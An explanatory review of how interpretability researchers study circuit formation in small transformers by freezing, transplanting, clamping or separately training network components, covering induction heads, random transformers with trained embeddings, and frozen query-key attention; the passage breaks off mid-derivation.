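# Freezing, transplanting and separately training parts of a neural network to study how circuits form

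## Circuits, how they form, and what holding part of a network fixed can test

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. In some trained networks, researchers can pick out a circuit, a few parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying whatever came after it. Most research on circuits takes a finished network and works out what its parts do. A smaller group of studies investigates how circuits form by intervening in training. The experimenter holds one part of the network constant while the rest trains, supplies a ready-made part, forces a part's output to a chosen value, or lets a part learn at a different speed, and then checks whether the circuit still appears and how long it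 takes.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The transformers are usually tiny because each experimental condition needs its own training run. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained networks small enough that a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

### The parts of a small transformer

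A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's parts, and later studies of circuits rely on that description.

The first part is the embedding, a table with one vector for each token, often with a second table for positions. The vector from the table starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

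Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable things. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head first computes how much position $i$ should read from each position $j$ up to and including itself:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

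The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key; a large product between them means a good match. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and those numbers are the attention pattern. (Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) The head then collects content from the positions it reads and writes the result into the stream:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

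An attention head's query and key weights (QK) determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output weights (OV) determine what it copies from those positions.

Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, process each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of their small models because they had made much less progress in understanding these layers. Many later experiments on circuits also leave them out. The last component is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector at a position into a score for every possible next token.

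All these weights start at random values. Training then repeats one operation. It measures the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right token a low probability, and computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Then it moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight but still multiply the result by the learning rate. A component is any named part that an experimenter can train or hold fixed separately, such as the embeddings, the QK weights or a single head.

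### The induction circuit on "A 0 B 1 A"

The most studied circuit in these experiments consists of two attention heads in different layers. Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for images of handwritten characters and digits for labels. The network has to give the label of the last character. Each sequence uses a new random pairing of characters and labels, so memorising the pairs doesn't help, and the network can only get "0" by looking back at what followed the first "A".

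A single attention head cannot do this. Its attention score for the second position depends on the tokens at the fifth position ("A") and the second ("0"), and a bare "0" contains no information about the "A" before it. Two layers can do it as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. The position of "0" reads from "A", and the position of "1" reads from "B".
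2. The OV weights of that head copy what it read into the residual stream. The second position now holds "0" together with a record that "A" came before; the fourth holds "1" with a record of "B".
3. In the second layer, the induction head takes its query from the current token, its keys from the records of preceding tokens, and its values from the labels.
4. The query "A" matches the key "A came before" at the second position, and nearly all of the attention goes there.
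5. The OV weights of the induction head copy "0" to the output.

The third step is routing. The label and the record of its predecessor lie along different directions in the same vector, and the induction head must read each from the right directions. Many layouts would work equally well, and which one a network ends up with depends on its random initialization. This complicates moving a part from one network to another.

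Induction heads occur in language models as well as in toy tasks. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found them in language models of up to about 13 billion parameters. They defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that continue a repeated sequence of random tokens by attending to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Presumably, neither half of the circuit is much use alone. An induction head matches against the records that a previous-token head writes, and those records go unused until an induction head exists. Each half therefore gets only a weak gradient signal until the other has formed, which is the usual explanation for the odd shape of the loss curve.

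### Plateaus, phase changes and grokking

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, and a phase change is a sudden drop in loss after a plateau. In the runs of Singh and colleagues, there were five possible labels, so random guessing would score 20%. The networks soon reached about 50% accuracy, the score expected from guessing between the two labels that appear in the sequence. They stayed there until the loss suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

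Olsson and colleagues saw a related event in language models, which appeared as a bump in the training loss. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the bump, their loss was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss) lower on the 500th token than on the 50th; afterward, the difference was about 0.4 nats. One-layer models, in which the circuit cannot form, showed no bump.

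Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under a thousand steps. Accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level, and improved very little before step 100,000. (They chose this run because it shows the effect dramatically, and they turned off weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero that speeds up generalisation.) In the phase change of Singh and colleagues the training loss itself falls, whereas in grokking it has already fallen and only performance on unseen examples changes.

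A circuit can form gradually even when accuracy jumps suddenly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three phases in networks that learn modular arithmetic. In the first, memorisation, the network memorises answers. In the second, circuit formation, a generalising circuit grows gradually alongside the memorised answers. In the third, cleanup, the network loses the memorised answers.

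### Why watching is not enough

Ordinary training updates every weight at every step. Suppose the previous-token head gets stronger at step 10,000 and the induction head at step 12,000. The previous-token head may have made the induction head learnable. The embeddings may instead have reached a usable form at step 9,000, allowing both heads to develop, one slightly more slowly. Or a weak early version of the induction head may have produced the gradient that formed the previous-token head. All three explanations fit the same training curves. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, classing the simultaneous appearance of induction heads and the phase change as correlational evidence and noting that nearly all their models had seen the same tokens in the same order.

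More detailed measurement does not remove this difficulty. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tracks the strengths of seven named circuit units in a three-layer transformer over 12 random seeds. Three induction circuits compete in these networks, and the units that strengthen together show which one wins. This reveals much more than a loss curve does, but not which unit, if any, caused the others to strengthen. Progress measures, which researchers compute on saved checkpoints of an ordinary training run, have the same limit.

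Removing a head from a trained network is a causal test of whether the network now uses that head, but it doesn't show whether the head mattered while the circuit was forming. The two answers can differ. Singh and colleagues found that removing any single second-layer head from a trained network lowered accuracy by at most about 1%, yet when they trained with only one such head active, the phase change came later.

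One early intervention did bear on formation. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. This hands every head the job of the previous-token head for free. One-layer models then acquired the ability to exploit earlier text that they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it sooner. So the missing piece really had been holding things up, at least in small models (Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence for large ones as weak). But the altered network is a different network, with an operation that ordinary transformers do not have. To stay closer to the original, one can leave the architecture alone and interfere with the learning.

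### Two groups of weights, two learning rates

Most such designs come down to one small change in the update rule. Split the weights into two groups, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and give each its own learning rate:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 - \eta_1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 - \eta_2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2}$$

Equal learning rates give ordinary training, while unequal rates let one group learn faster than the other. Setting $\eta_2 = 0$ freezes the second group at its existing values, which determine the kind of experiment. They can be the random starting values, or weights from a network that has already learned the task, in which case the experiment is a transplant.

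*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) gives a clear example of training one part of a network while holding the rest fixed. It divides the network into an embedding $E$, intermediate layers $F$ and an unembedding $U$. Full training adjusts all three to minimise the loss. Zhong and Andreas train only $E$ and $U$ and leave $F$ at its random initial values, so the trained part $\theta_1$ is $(E, U)$ and the frozen part $\theta_2$ is $F$.

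The rates can also change partway through a run. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a network that mixes ordinary attention blocks with another type, labelled KDA. In one experiment, the whole network trains until the KDA blocks are frozen at one of 24 points between update 0 and update 600. In a second, the KDA blocks start learning again at update 501. Each run continues from the saved optimiser state and uses the same data order, so differences between runs come from the timing of the freeze.

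Clamping doesn't fit the rule as well. It means overwriting an activation (a value the network computes on the way to its output) at every training step. Weights that feed only into the overwritten value get no gradient because they no longer affect the loss, while the other weights learn as usual. Suppressing a component means adding a penalty on its activity to the loss. Resetting it means returning its weights to earlier values during training.

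Freezing a component does not wall it off from learning elsewhere. Take two layers in a row, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The gradient for the first layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = W_2^{\top} g\, x^{\top}$$

and $W_2$ appears in it whether or not $W_2$ is itself learning. The frozen layer passes the error signal back to whatever comes before it, and the earlier layer learns to produce inputs that the frozen one happens to handle well. Without this, Zhong and Andreas could not have trained an embedding that sits underneath a stack of frozen random layers. It also means that a frozen random component is not an absent one. The rest of the network adapts to it.

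### Frozen weights and frozen patterns

A head's attention pattern can still change during training when its QK weights are frozen. In the formula for $A_{ij}$ above, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stay fixed, but $x_i$ and $x_j$ come from the residual stream, which changes as the embeddings and earlier layers train. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tests both freezing the weights and freezing the pattern. Its Frozen-QK model keeps random query and key weights throughout training, while its MixiT model replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix that is the same for every input. Both could be described as "random attention", but on a retrieval task with up to 30 key-value pairs, which transformers typically solve with induction heads, Frozen-QK reached 97% accuracy and MixiT 11%.

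A fixed attention pattern can be non-random and can differ between inputs. Singh and colleagues clamped a head so that it always attended to the correct label, wherever that label was in the sequence. The head's output could still change because training still updated its OV weights. Elhage and colleagues use "freezing attention patterns" for a different method, which involves no training. They run a trained network once, record its attention patterns, and impose them on a second run to study the OV weights in isolation.

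Any frozen part that has trainable parts before it can also change its response to a given input, because training changes the signals it receives. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) tested this directly on an image network trained on photographs, then retrained to read digits with 70% of its units frozen. When Aguilar cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, a frozen core chosen for how much its units contributed kept 57% accuracy on the photographs. With the connections left in place, the same selection rule did worse than choosing units at random. His transformer experiments had no such cuts, since frozen neurons there read a residual stream that other layers keep changing. Aguilar was studying how to keep old skills during retraining, not how circuits form, but trainable parts can alter a frozen part's inputs in both cases. Only a part with nothing trainable upstream,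 such as a frozen embedding table, gives a constant response to a given input.

### The designs and the question each one answers

| Design | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at random values | Leaves a component at its random starting weights while the rest trains | Can the circuit form without any learning in this component? |
| Transplant | Puts weights or attention patterns from a trained network into another network, then trains it | Does having this component from the start shorten or remove the plateau? |
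| Clamp | Forces an activation to a chosen value at every training step | How does the rest of the circuit develop when this step is already perfect? |
| Separate learning rates | Trains every component, with a different step size for each group | Does the speed of this component decide when the circuit appears? |
| Suppress or reset | Penalises a component's activity, or returns its weights to earlier values, during training | Does training depend on this component at this stage, or does it find another route? |

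A single run of any of these experiments can mislead. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports freezing either layer of a two-layer model for the first 1,000 steps. Without freezing, the model learned the hard version of an addition task at step 19,500. Freezing the output layer delayed this to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. That run alone would suggest that one layer should learn first, but with another random seed, both freezes delayed addition. The effect had no consistent direction in a six-layer model either.

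The ideas behind these designs are older than transformers. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, found that image networks with random, untrained convolutional filters could do almost as well as networks with learned ones. In a 2011 follow-up, as Zhong and Andreas summarise it, Saxe and colleagues found that training improved performance rather little compared with changing the architecture. But Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found that random lower layers did worse on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, than the earlier work had reported for small datasets. Their main experiment was the forerunner of the transplant. They copied the first few layers of a trained eight-layer network into a new one, froze them, and trained the layers above.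 As a control, they also reused the copied layers for their original task. The forerunner of clamping is optogenetics, in which neuroscientists make particular neurons in living tissue sensitive to light, then use light to control their activity. Singh and colleagues named their software an "artificial optogenetics" framework after it.

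## Training only the embeddings of a randomly initialised transformer

Random layers work well in small image networks, where they only have to supply features for the trained layers above them. Carrying out an algorithm seems harder. To test whether random layers can do it, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding $E$ and the unembedding $U$ around the frozen layers $F$. They call the result a random transformer, although only $F$ stays random.

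Full training and embedding-only training minimise the same loss over different weights. With $E$ covering both the token and the positional embeddings, the objectives are

$$\text{Full training:}\quad \min_{E,F,U}\ \sum -\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n;\ E,F,U)$$

$$\text{Embedding-only training:}\quad \min_{E,U}\ \sum -\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n;\ E,F,U)$$

If the second objective reaches a low loss, the random layers can carry out the task, given a suitable way of writing the inputs as vectors and reading the output vectors. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already perform the task, up to a choice of encoding.

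### Four tasks at two widths

Most of their networks had two layers and a width of 1024 (the length of the residual-stream vector). In these networks, $F$ holds about 25.2 million weights, while the trained tables hold between 90,000 and 627,000, depending on the task.

The experiments used four algorithmic tasks. In modular addition, the network trains on 95% of all sums modulo 199 and is tested on the other 5%. In needle-in-a-haystack, it sees up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then has to give the value paired with one of the markers, a task suited to induction heads. In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers, written backwards so that the carries run in reading order. In parenthesis balancing, it has to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random initialisations.

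| Task | Random, width 1024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

For comparison, a fully trained LSTM (an older, recurrent design) of width 1024 reached only 53% on decimal addition. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained transformer's odd score of 92.3% to imperfect training settings.

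Parenthesis balancing is weak evidence, though, because a network of width 512 that used a plain running sum over earlier tokens instead of attention still scored 97.3% on it. The same design scored 17.7% on needle-in-a-haystack and 26.4% on decimal addition. Those two tasks seem to need attention that depends on the input, and frozen random query and key weights were enough to provide it.

The collapse at width 16 is harder to interpret because a random network this narrow has both fewer random computations to choose from and 64 times fewer trainable numbers per token. Narrowness alone doesn't prevent a network from learning modular addition, since full training at width 16 reached 97.2%.

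### Freezing one table at a time

Zhong and Andreas then froze parts of the trained ends as well, again at width 1024.

| What trains | Modular addition, training sums | Modular addition, unseen sums | Needle-in-a-haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and positional embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
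| Everything except positional embeddings | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100.0% |

When only the unembedding is trained, the random layers act as a reservoir, supplying fixed random features to a linear readout. The model did no better than guessing on unseen modular sums. This result, in the first row, rules out the simplest reading of "already present", in which random layers compute the answer from random embeddings and only the readout needs training.

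Training the embeddings alone was enough for three tasks. The unembedding stayed random, so the computation in those tasks can't happen in a learned unembedding. Training the embeddings was not enough for modular addition, where the network fitted two thirds of its training sums and got almost no unseen sums right. A likely reason is that the known algorithms for this task need output vectors arranged on a circle to match the inputs, and random vectors aren't arranged that way.

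Leaving the positional embeddings random did not reduce accuracy on modular addition, where the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%, so trained token embeddings do not fully explain how the network does that task. The network has to line up digits by place, but a digit has the same token embedding in every position. In a solution that Zhong and Andreas wrote out by hand, the embedding for position $i$ contains $10^i$ and a small multiple of $10^{-i}$, so that attention can weight each digit by its place value.

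### Induction heads and circles in frozen layers

In the needle-in-a-haystack task, one first-layer head attended from each value to the marker before it, and one second-layer head attended from the final query to the correct value. This is the usual pairing of a previous-token head with an induction head, and it formed without any change to the QK or OV weights. Zhong and Andreas based this on the attention pattern of an example network and did not remove the heads to check that the network used them.

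Part of the matching has to come from the embedding table. In this task, the final query and the marker it refers to are different tokens with separate embedding vectors. Random weights can't encode that query token 159 goes with marker 129, so training must have placed those two vectors where the frozen QK weights give the pair a high score.

On modular addition, the token embeddings formed a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had described two algorithms that use such circles. Both place the number $a$ at $(\cos w a, \sin w a)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs together. The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in. Their scores for a candidate answer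 $c$ differ by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Two measures distinguish Clock from Pizza. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the two inputs' embeddings. It is near 1 for Pizza and lower for Clock. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. It is high for Clock, whose scores don't depend on the difference, and low for Pizza.

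The random transformer scored 0.88 on both symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Zhong and Andreas call this consistent with a Clock-like solution, but the symmetricity score makes that doubtful. The reference Clock network of Zhong and colleagues scored 0.33 on symmetricity and 0.85 on distance irrelevance, while their Pizza network scored 0.99 and 0.17. The random transformer is therefore close to Clock on distance irrelevance but much closer to Pizza on symmetricity, and Zhong and colleagues had recommended using high symmetricity to rule Clock out.

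Later work has undermined the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and grouped their neurons by frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the activations formed the same disc. They conclude that the Clock circuit as first described "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that both use one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. These networks were fully trained, so the random transformer's algorithm remains unidentified, and the finding that its embeddings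 are circular is better supported.

### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to what they call subspace selection. A random layer transforms vectors differently depending on their direction. Training finds embeddings that keep the activations within a few directions where the layer happens to do what the task requires.

To measure this, they collected activations from trained networks and computed how much of the variance lay along the top ten principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They also computed how much lay in the ten most variable neurons, which are individual entries of the activation vector. A high share in the principal components means that the activations occupy a small subspace. A high share in the ten neurons would mean that the network relies on a few neurons, as in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large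 random networks contain small subnetworks that can match the performance of the full network.

For modular addition, the top ten principal components held 63.6% of the variance after the random transformer's first layer, and the top ten neurons held 3.3%. (Variance spread evenly over 1024 directions would put about 1% in any ten.) The corresponding figures for the fully trained transformer were 21.5% and 1.6%. On needle-in-a-haystack, the induction task, full training concentrated the variance more, with 83.5% in the top ten components compared with 30.0% for the random transformer. Fully trained transformers can therefore also have low-dimensional activations. A small vocabulary also produces some concentration by itself, as in parenthesis balancing, which has only four tokens.

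Variance is an indirect measure, since a direction with little variance can still carry information the network needs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a causal test on fully trained one-layer networks that had learned a four-state Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one. A three-dimensional subspace was necessary and sufficient for the networks' performance. Zhong and Andreas did not run this kind of test.

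If random transformers succeed only when a task fits in a small subspace, they should fail as the required subspace grows. To test this, the experimenters controlled the subspace's size by using small random transformers of various widths as targets. Each target had three layers, two heads and enlarged weights, so that different inputs gave clearly different outputs. They then trained only the embeddings of a different random transformer to reproduce each target's output probabilities on random 40-token sequences. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, while fully trained networks did much better. This supports subspace selection better than the variance figures do, because the experimenters set the size of the computation themselves.

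### Memorisation and stories

Transformers with random layers memorise far fewer facts than fully trained ones. Zhong and Andreas generated a random answer between 1 and 512 for each of the 262,144 possible pairs of two numbers in that range, so each answer contained 9 bits of information. A fully trained two-layer network of width 128 learned 80.5% of the answers, while a random transformer learned 4.5%. The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but that explains only a small part of the gap, because it stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained network.

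Language needs both stored associations and rules, and the results fell in between. On TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, while fully trained networks got down to 1.35. A fully trained network of width 32 matched the random transformer with about 0.7 million trainable weights, compared with about 10 million. Random transformers with two layers did slightly better than those with four. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense.

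### Already present, or supplied by the embeddings?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some non-linear map will match any model to any algorithm, and it reports near-perfect maps even for randomly initialised language models. The claim that a random network contains an algorithm "up to a choice of encoding" is therefore empty unless the encoding is restricted. Zhong and Andreas restricted it heavily. Neither an embedding table nor a linear unembedding can combine information from two tokens, so the frozen layers must do that.

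How much credit does this give the random layers? Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that a wide enough random transformer can, with probability 1, exactly reproduce any transformer with the same number of heads and layers, given the right embedding. They compare the embedding to a program and the frozen layers to a general-purpose computer. The basic proof covers networks made only of attention. It writes the output as a sum over paths, one for each way of picking a head in every layer. It then solves for an embedding that gives every head the target's attention pattern and every path the target's value and output weights. With $H$ heads per layer (more than one), $L$ layers, heads of size $d$ and $v$ kinds of token, a sufficient width is

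$$m = \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L v$$

For four heads, two layers, heads of size 24 and four tokens, this comes to 1024. The requirement grows exponentially with depth, and Liu and colleagues prove that it must do so for any construction that copies attention patterns.

On this account, a random transformer contains induction heads in the way a new computer contains every program that will fit in its memory, and it also contains useless computations in this way. The success of embedding-only training therefore can't explain why ordinary training produces induction heads in particular.

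A proof that an embedding exists doesn't mean that gradient descent will find it. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does, in experiments that partly replicate Zhong and Andreas. With attention alone, frozen random networks scored 29.4% on a basic induction task, where guessing gives 20%. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation (which rescales each vector to a standard size) raised this to 96.1%, and the networks scored between 85.7% and 92.6% on versions that chain two to four look-ups. Accuracy on parenthesis balancing rose from 94.4% to 100%. However, the proof does not extend to standard layer normalisation, so it covers only the networks that trained badly. The frozen values also matter somewhat, since a network that Liu and colleagues designed by hand, with frozen attention weights of 0 and 1, scored 100% on all of these tasks once it had the same two additions.

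*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports less success with a frozen random six-layer transformer, used as a control for frozen layers from the pretrained language model Gemma 4 31B. The random layers supported some learning of copying and addition but levelled off at a higher loss than the Gemma layers did. On a cellular-automaton task, the loss stayed at chance for 50,000 steps. With only two random seeds, the result suggests only that some frozen random transformers may not work.

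### Prompting a random transformer

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (August 2026) freeze the whole network at random values, including the embedding and the output layer. They adapt it only through a soft prompt, a series of freely chosen vectors placed before the input. They prove that a single random attention head can then approximate any function in the broad class of Hölder functions, whose values can't change too abruptly between nearby points.

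The proof builds on the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an old statistical method that predicts the value at $x$ by averaging known examples $(x_i, y_i)$, giving more weight to nearby ones:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

Here $h$ sets how near an example must be to count. Softmax attention is also an average with exponential weights, so it remains to choose prompt vectors that make the two agree. In the simpler case, where only the attention weights are random, each prompt vector $p_i$ must satisfy

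$$W_x\, p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad w_1^{\top} p_i = \beta - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}, \qquad w_V^{\top} p_i = y_i$$

$W_x$ and $w_1$ come from the frozen query and key weights, and $w_V$ from the frozen value weights. The first two conditions set the attention that the example receives, and the third sets what the head copies from it. The constant $\beta$ draws attention away from the query itself, which would otherwise distort the average. Inputs with $d$ coordinates give $d+2$ equations, and the number of free entries in the prompt vector equals the network's width. Random Gaussian weights make the equations independent with probability 1, so a solution exists.

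Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt with larger vectors. For a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, the squared error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a prompt of $n$ vectors, so halving it takes about four times as many vectors. In experiments on such a function, the constructed prompts gave almost the same results as the estimator. Prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better when only the attention weights were random, but learned nothing useful in the fully random network. Hsu and Lai attribute that failure to the scale of the random weights, which made the attention scores too large for gradient methods. Zhong and Andreas started from much smaller weights, so their networks may not have the same problem.

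Each prompt vector encodes one example together with its answer, so the prompt contains everything specific to the function, and the frozen head computes a general-purpose weighted average. This supports the view that the trained inputs supply what is specific to the task, though the theorem covers only a single attention layer without feed-forward weights. Embedding-only training tests the frozen layers more strictly, because its tables have to work for combinations of tokens that never appeared in training, such as the unseen modular sums.

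A transformer can also learn with its embeddings frozen and its other layers trained. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes a language model whose token embeddings were fixed images of random black-and-white noise. The model still converged, though 5 to 10 times more slowly. Successful training with one part frozen therefore doesn't show where learning takes place when every part can change. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the circuits of a fully trained network develop from ones like those they found or in an entirely different way.

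## Freezing attention or feed-forward weights at random values

Zhong and Andreas froze every layer between the embedding and the unembedding, so their results can't separate the attention weights from the feed-forward weights. Dong and colleagues froze one kind of weight at a time and trained the rest. They compared a standard transformer, built like Meta's Llama language models, with three variants:

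- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key weights of every layer at their random starting values. The value weights, feed-forward layers and embeddings all train.
- Frozen-MLP keeps the feed-forward weights at their starting values and trains the attention weights.
- MixiT (for "Mixing Transformer") has no queries or keys. Each head has a fixed random matrix that sets how much every position reads from every other, whatever the tokens are. All the other weights train.

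### Keeping positions distinct in MixiT

Deep stacks of random attention layers tend to suffer from rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become more alike with each layer, until later layers can hardly tell the tokens apart. Dong and colleagues designed MixiT's attention layer to prevent this. Let $h$ be a matrix with one column for each of $m$ positions, each column being a residual-stream vector of length $n$. The layer computes

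$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = W^V h\,\big(I + W^M - \bar W^M\big)$$

$W^V$ holds the trained value weights. $W^M$ is the frozen random matrix, whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{nm}$, and $\bar W^M$ contains its column averages. The identity matrix $I$ makes each position read mainly from itself, and $W^M$ mixes in a little of the others. Subtracting the column averages makes the weights for each position sum to one, as softmax weights do, but some of MixiT's weights are negative.

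The small standard deviation keeps the signal stable. If the vectors are unrelated and similar in size, the random mixing changes each one by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length per layer. These changes accumulate like the steps of a random walk, so after $d$ layers they total about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which stays finite when depth and width grow together. Dong and colleagues make this precise by proving that, in this limit, the overlaps between positions follow a well-defined random process and do not collapse. Their proof covers an untrained stack of attention layers without feed-forward layers.

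MixiT scored 100% on decimal addition with 2, 8 and 16 layers. The random transformer of Zhong and Andreas scored 100% with 2 layers, 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16. Unlike the random transformer, MixiT trains its feed-forward layers, so stable attention may not explain the whole difference. The covariance between the final vectors of different tokens in Wikipedia text is a more direct measurement. It rose from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32 in the random transformer, but never exceeded 0.003 in MixiT.

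Dong and colleagues offer rank collapse as an explanation for subspace selection, the finding that random transformers work within a few directions. It is probably only part of the explanation, because most of the networks in which Zhong and Andreas measured subspace selection had two layers, the depth at which the vectors were least alike. Rank collapse may well explain why extra depth hurts random transformers.

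### Retrieval with random queries and keys

Two of the tasks, retrieval and k-hop, normally call for induction heads. Retrieval is the needle-in-a-haystack task, with up to 30 key-value pairs. The k-hop task chains several look-ups together. In the sequence "a d c a d a", the current token is the final "a". The previous "a" is followed by "d", and the "d" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". The experiment used sequences of 100 tokens, up to 16 hops and five layers.

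| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

MixiT's retrieval score is no better than picking one of the values in the sequence at random, which would be right about 13% of the time because the number of pairs varied uniformly between 1 and 30. Frozen-QK lost only about three percentage points on each task, but its accuracy fell sooner than that of the standard and Frozen-MLP networks as the number of pairs increased. Learned query and key weights therefore seem to help with harder retrieval, even if the circuit can form without them.

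An example from a trained Frozen-QK network showed the usual previous-token head in the first layer and induction head in the second.

### How an induction head can form around a fixed matrix

The query and key weights of a head affect its attention scores only through their product, $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, which is fixed in Frozen-QK. An induction head needs $M$ to give a high score when two tokens are equal, and a random matrix is not expected to do that. But training can still change the vectors that $M$ multiplies. A simplified calculation, which leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward layers, shows one way this can produce high scores for equal tokens.

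1. A first-layer head has to read from the previous position. In these models, rotary position embeddings turn each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Training can add a shared component to all the token embeddings, chosen so that the fixed weights favour a distance of one. It can also build on whichever random head already leans that way.
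2. This head writes a record of the preceding token into the residual stream. If that token is $b$, with embedding $e_b$, the record is $P e_b$, where $P$ is the product of the head's output and value weights. $P$ is trainable.
3. In the second layer, suppose the current token is $a$. Ignoring position, its score for a place that holds the record of $b$ is

$$s(a,b) = e_a^\top M P\, e_b$$

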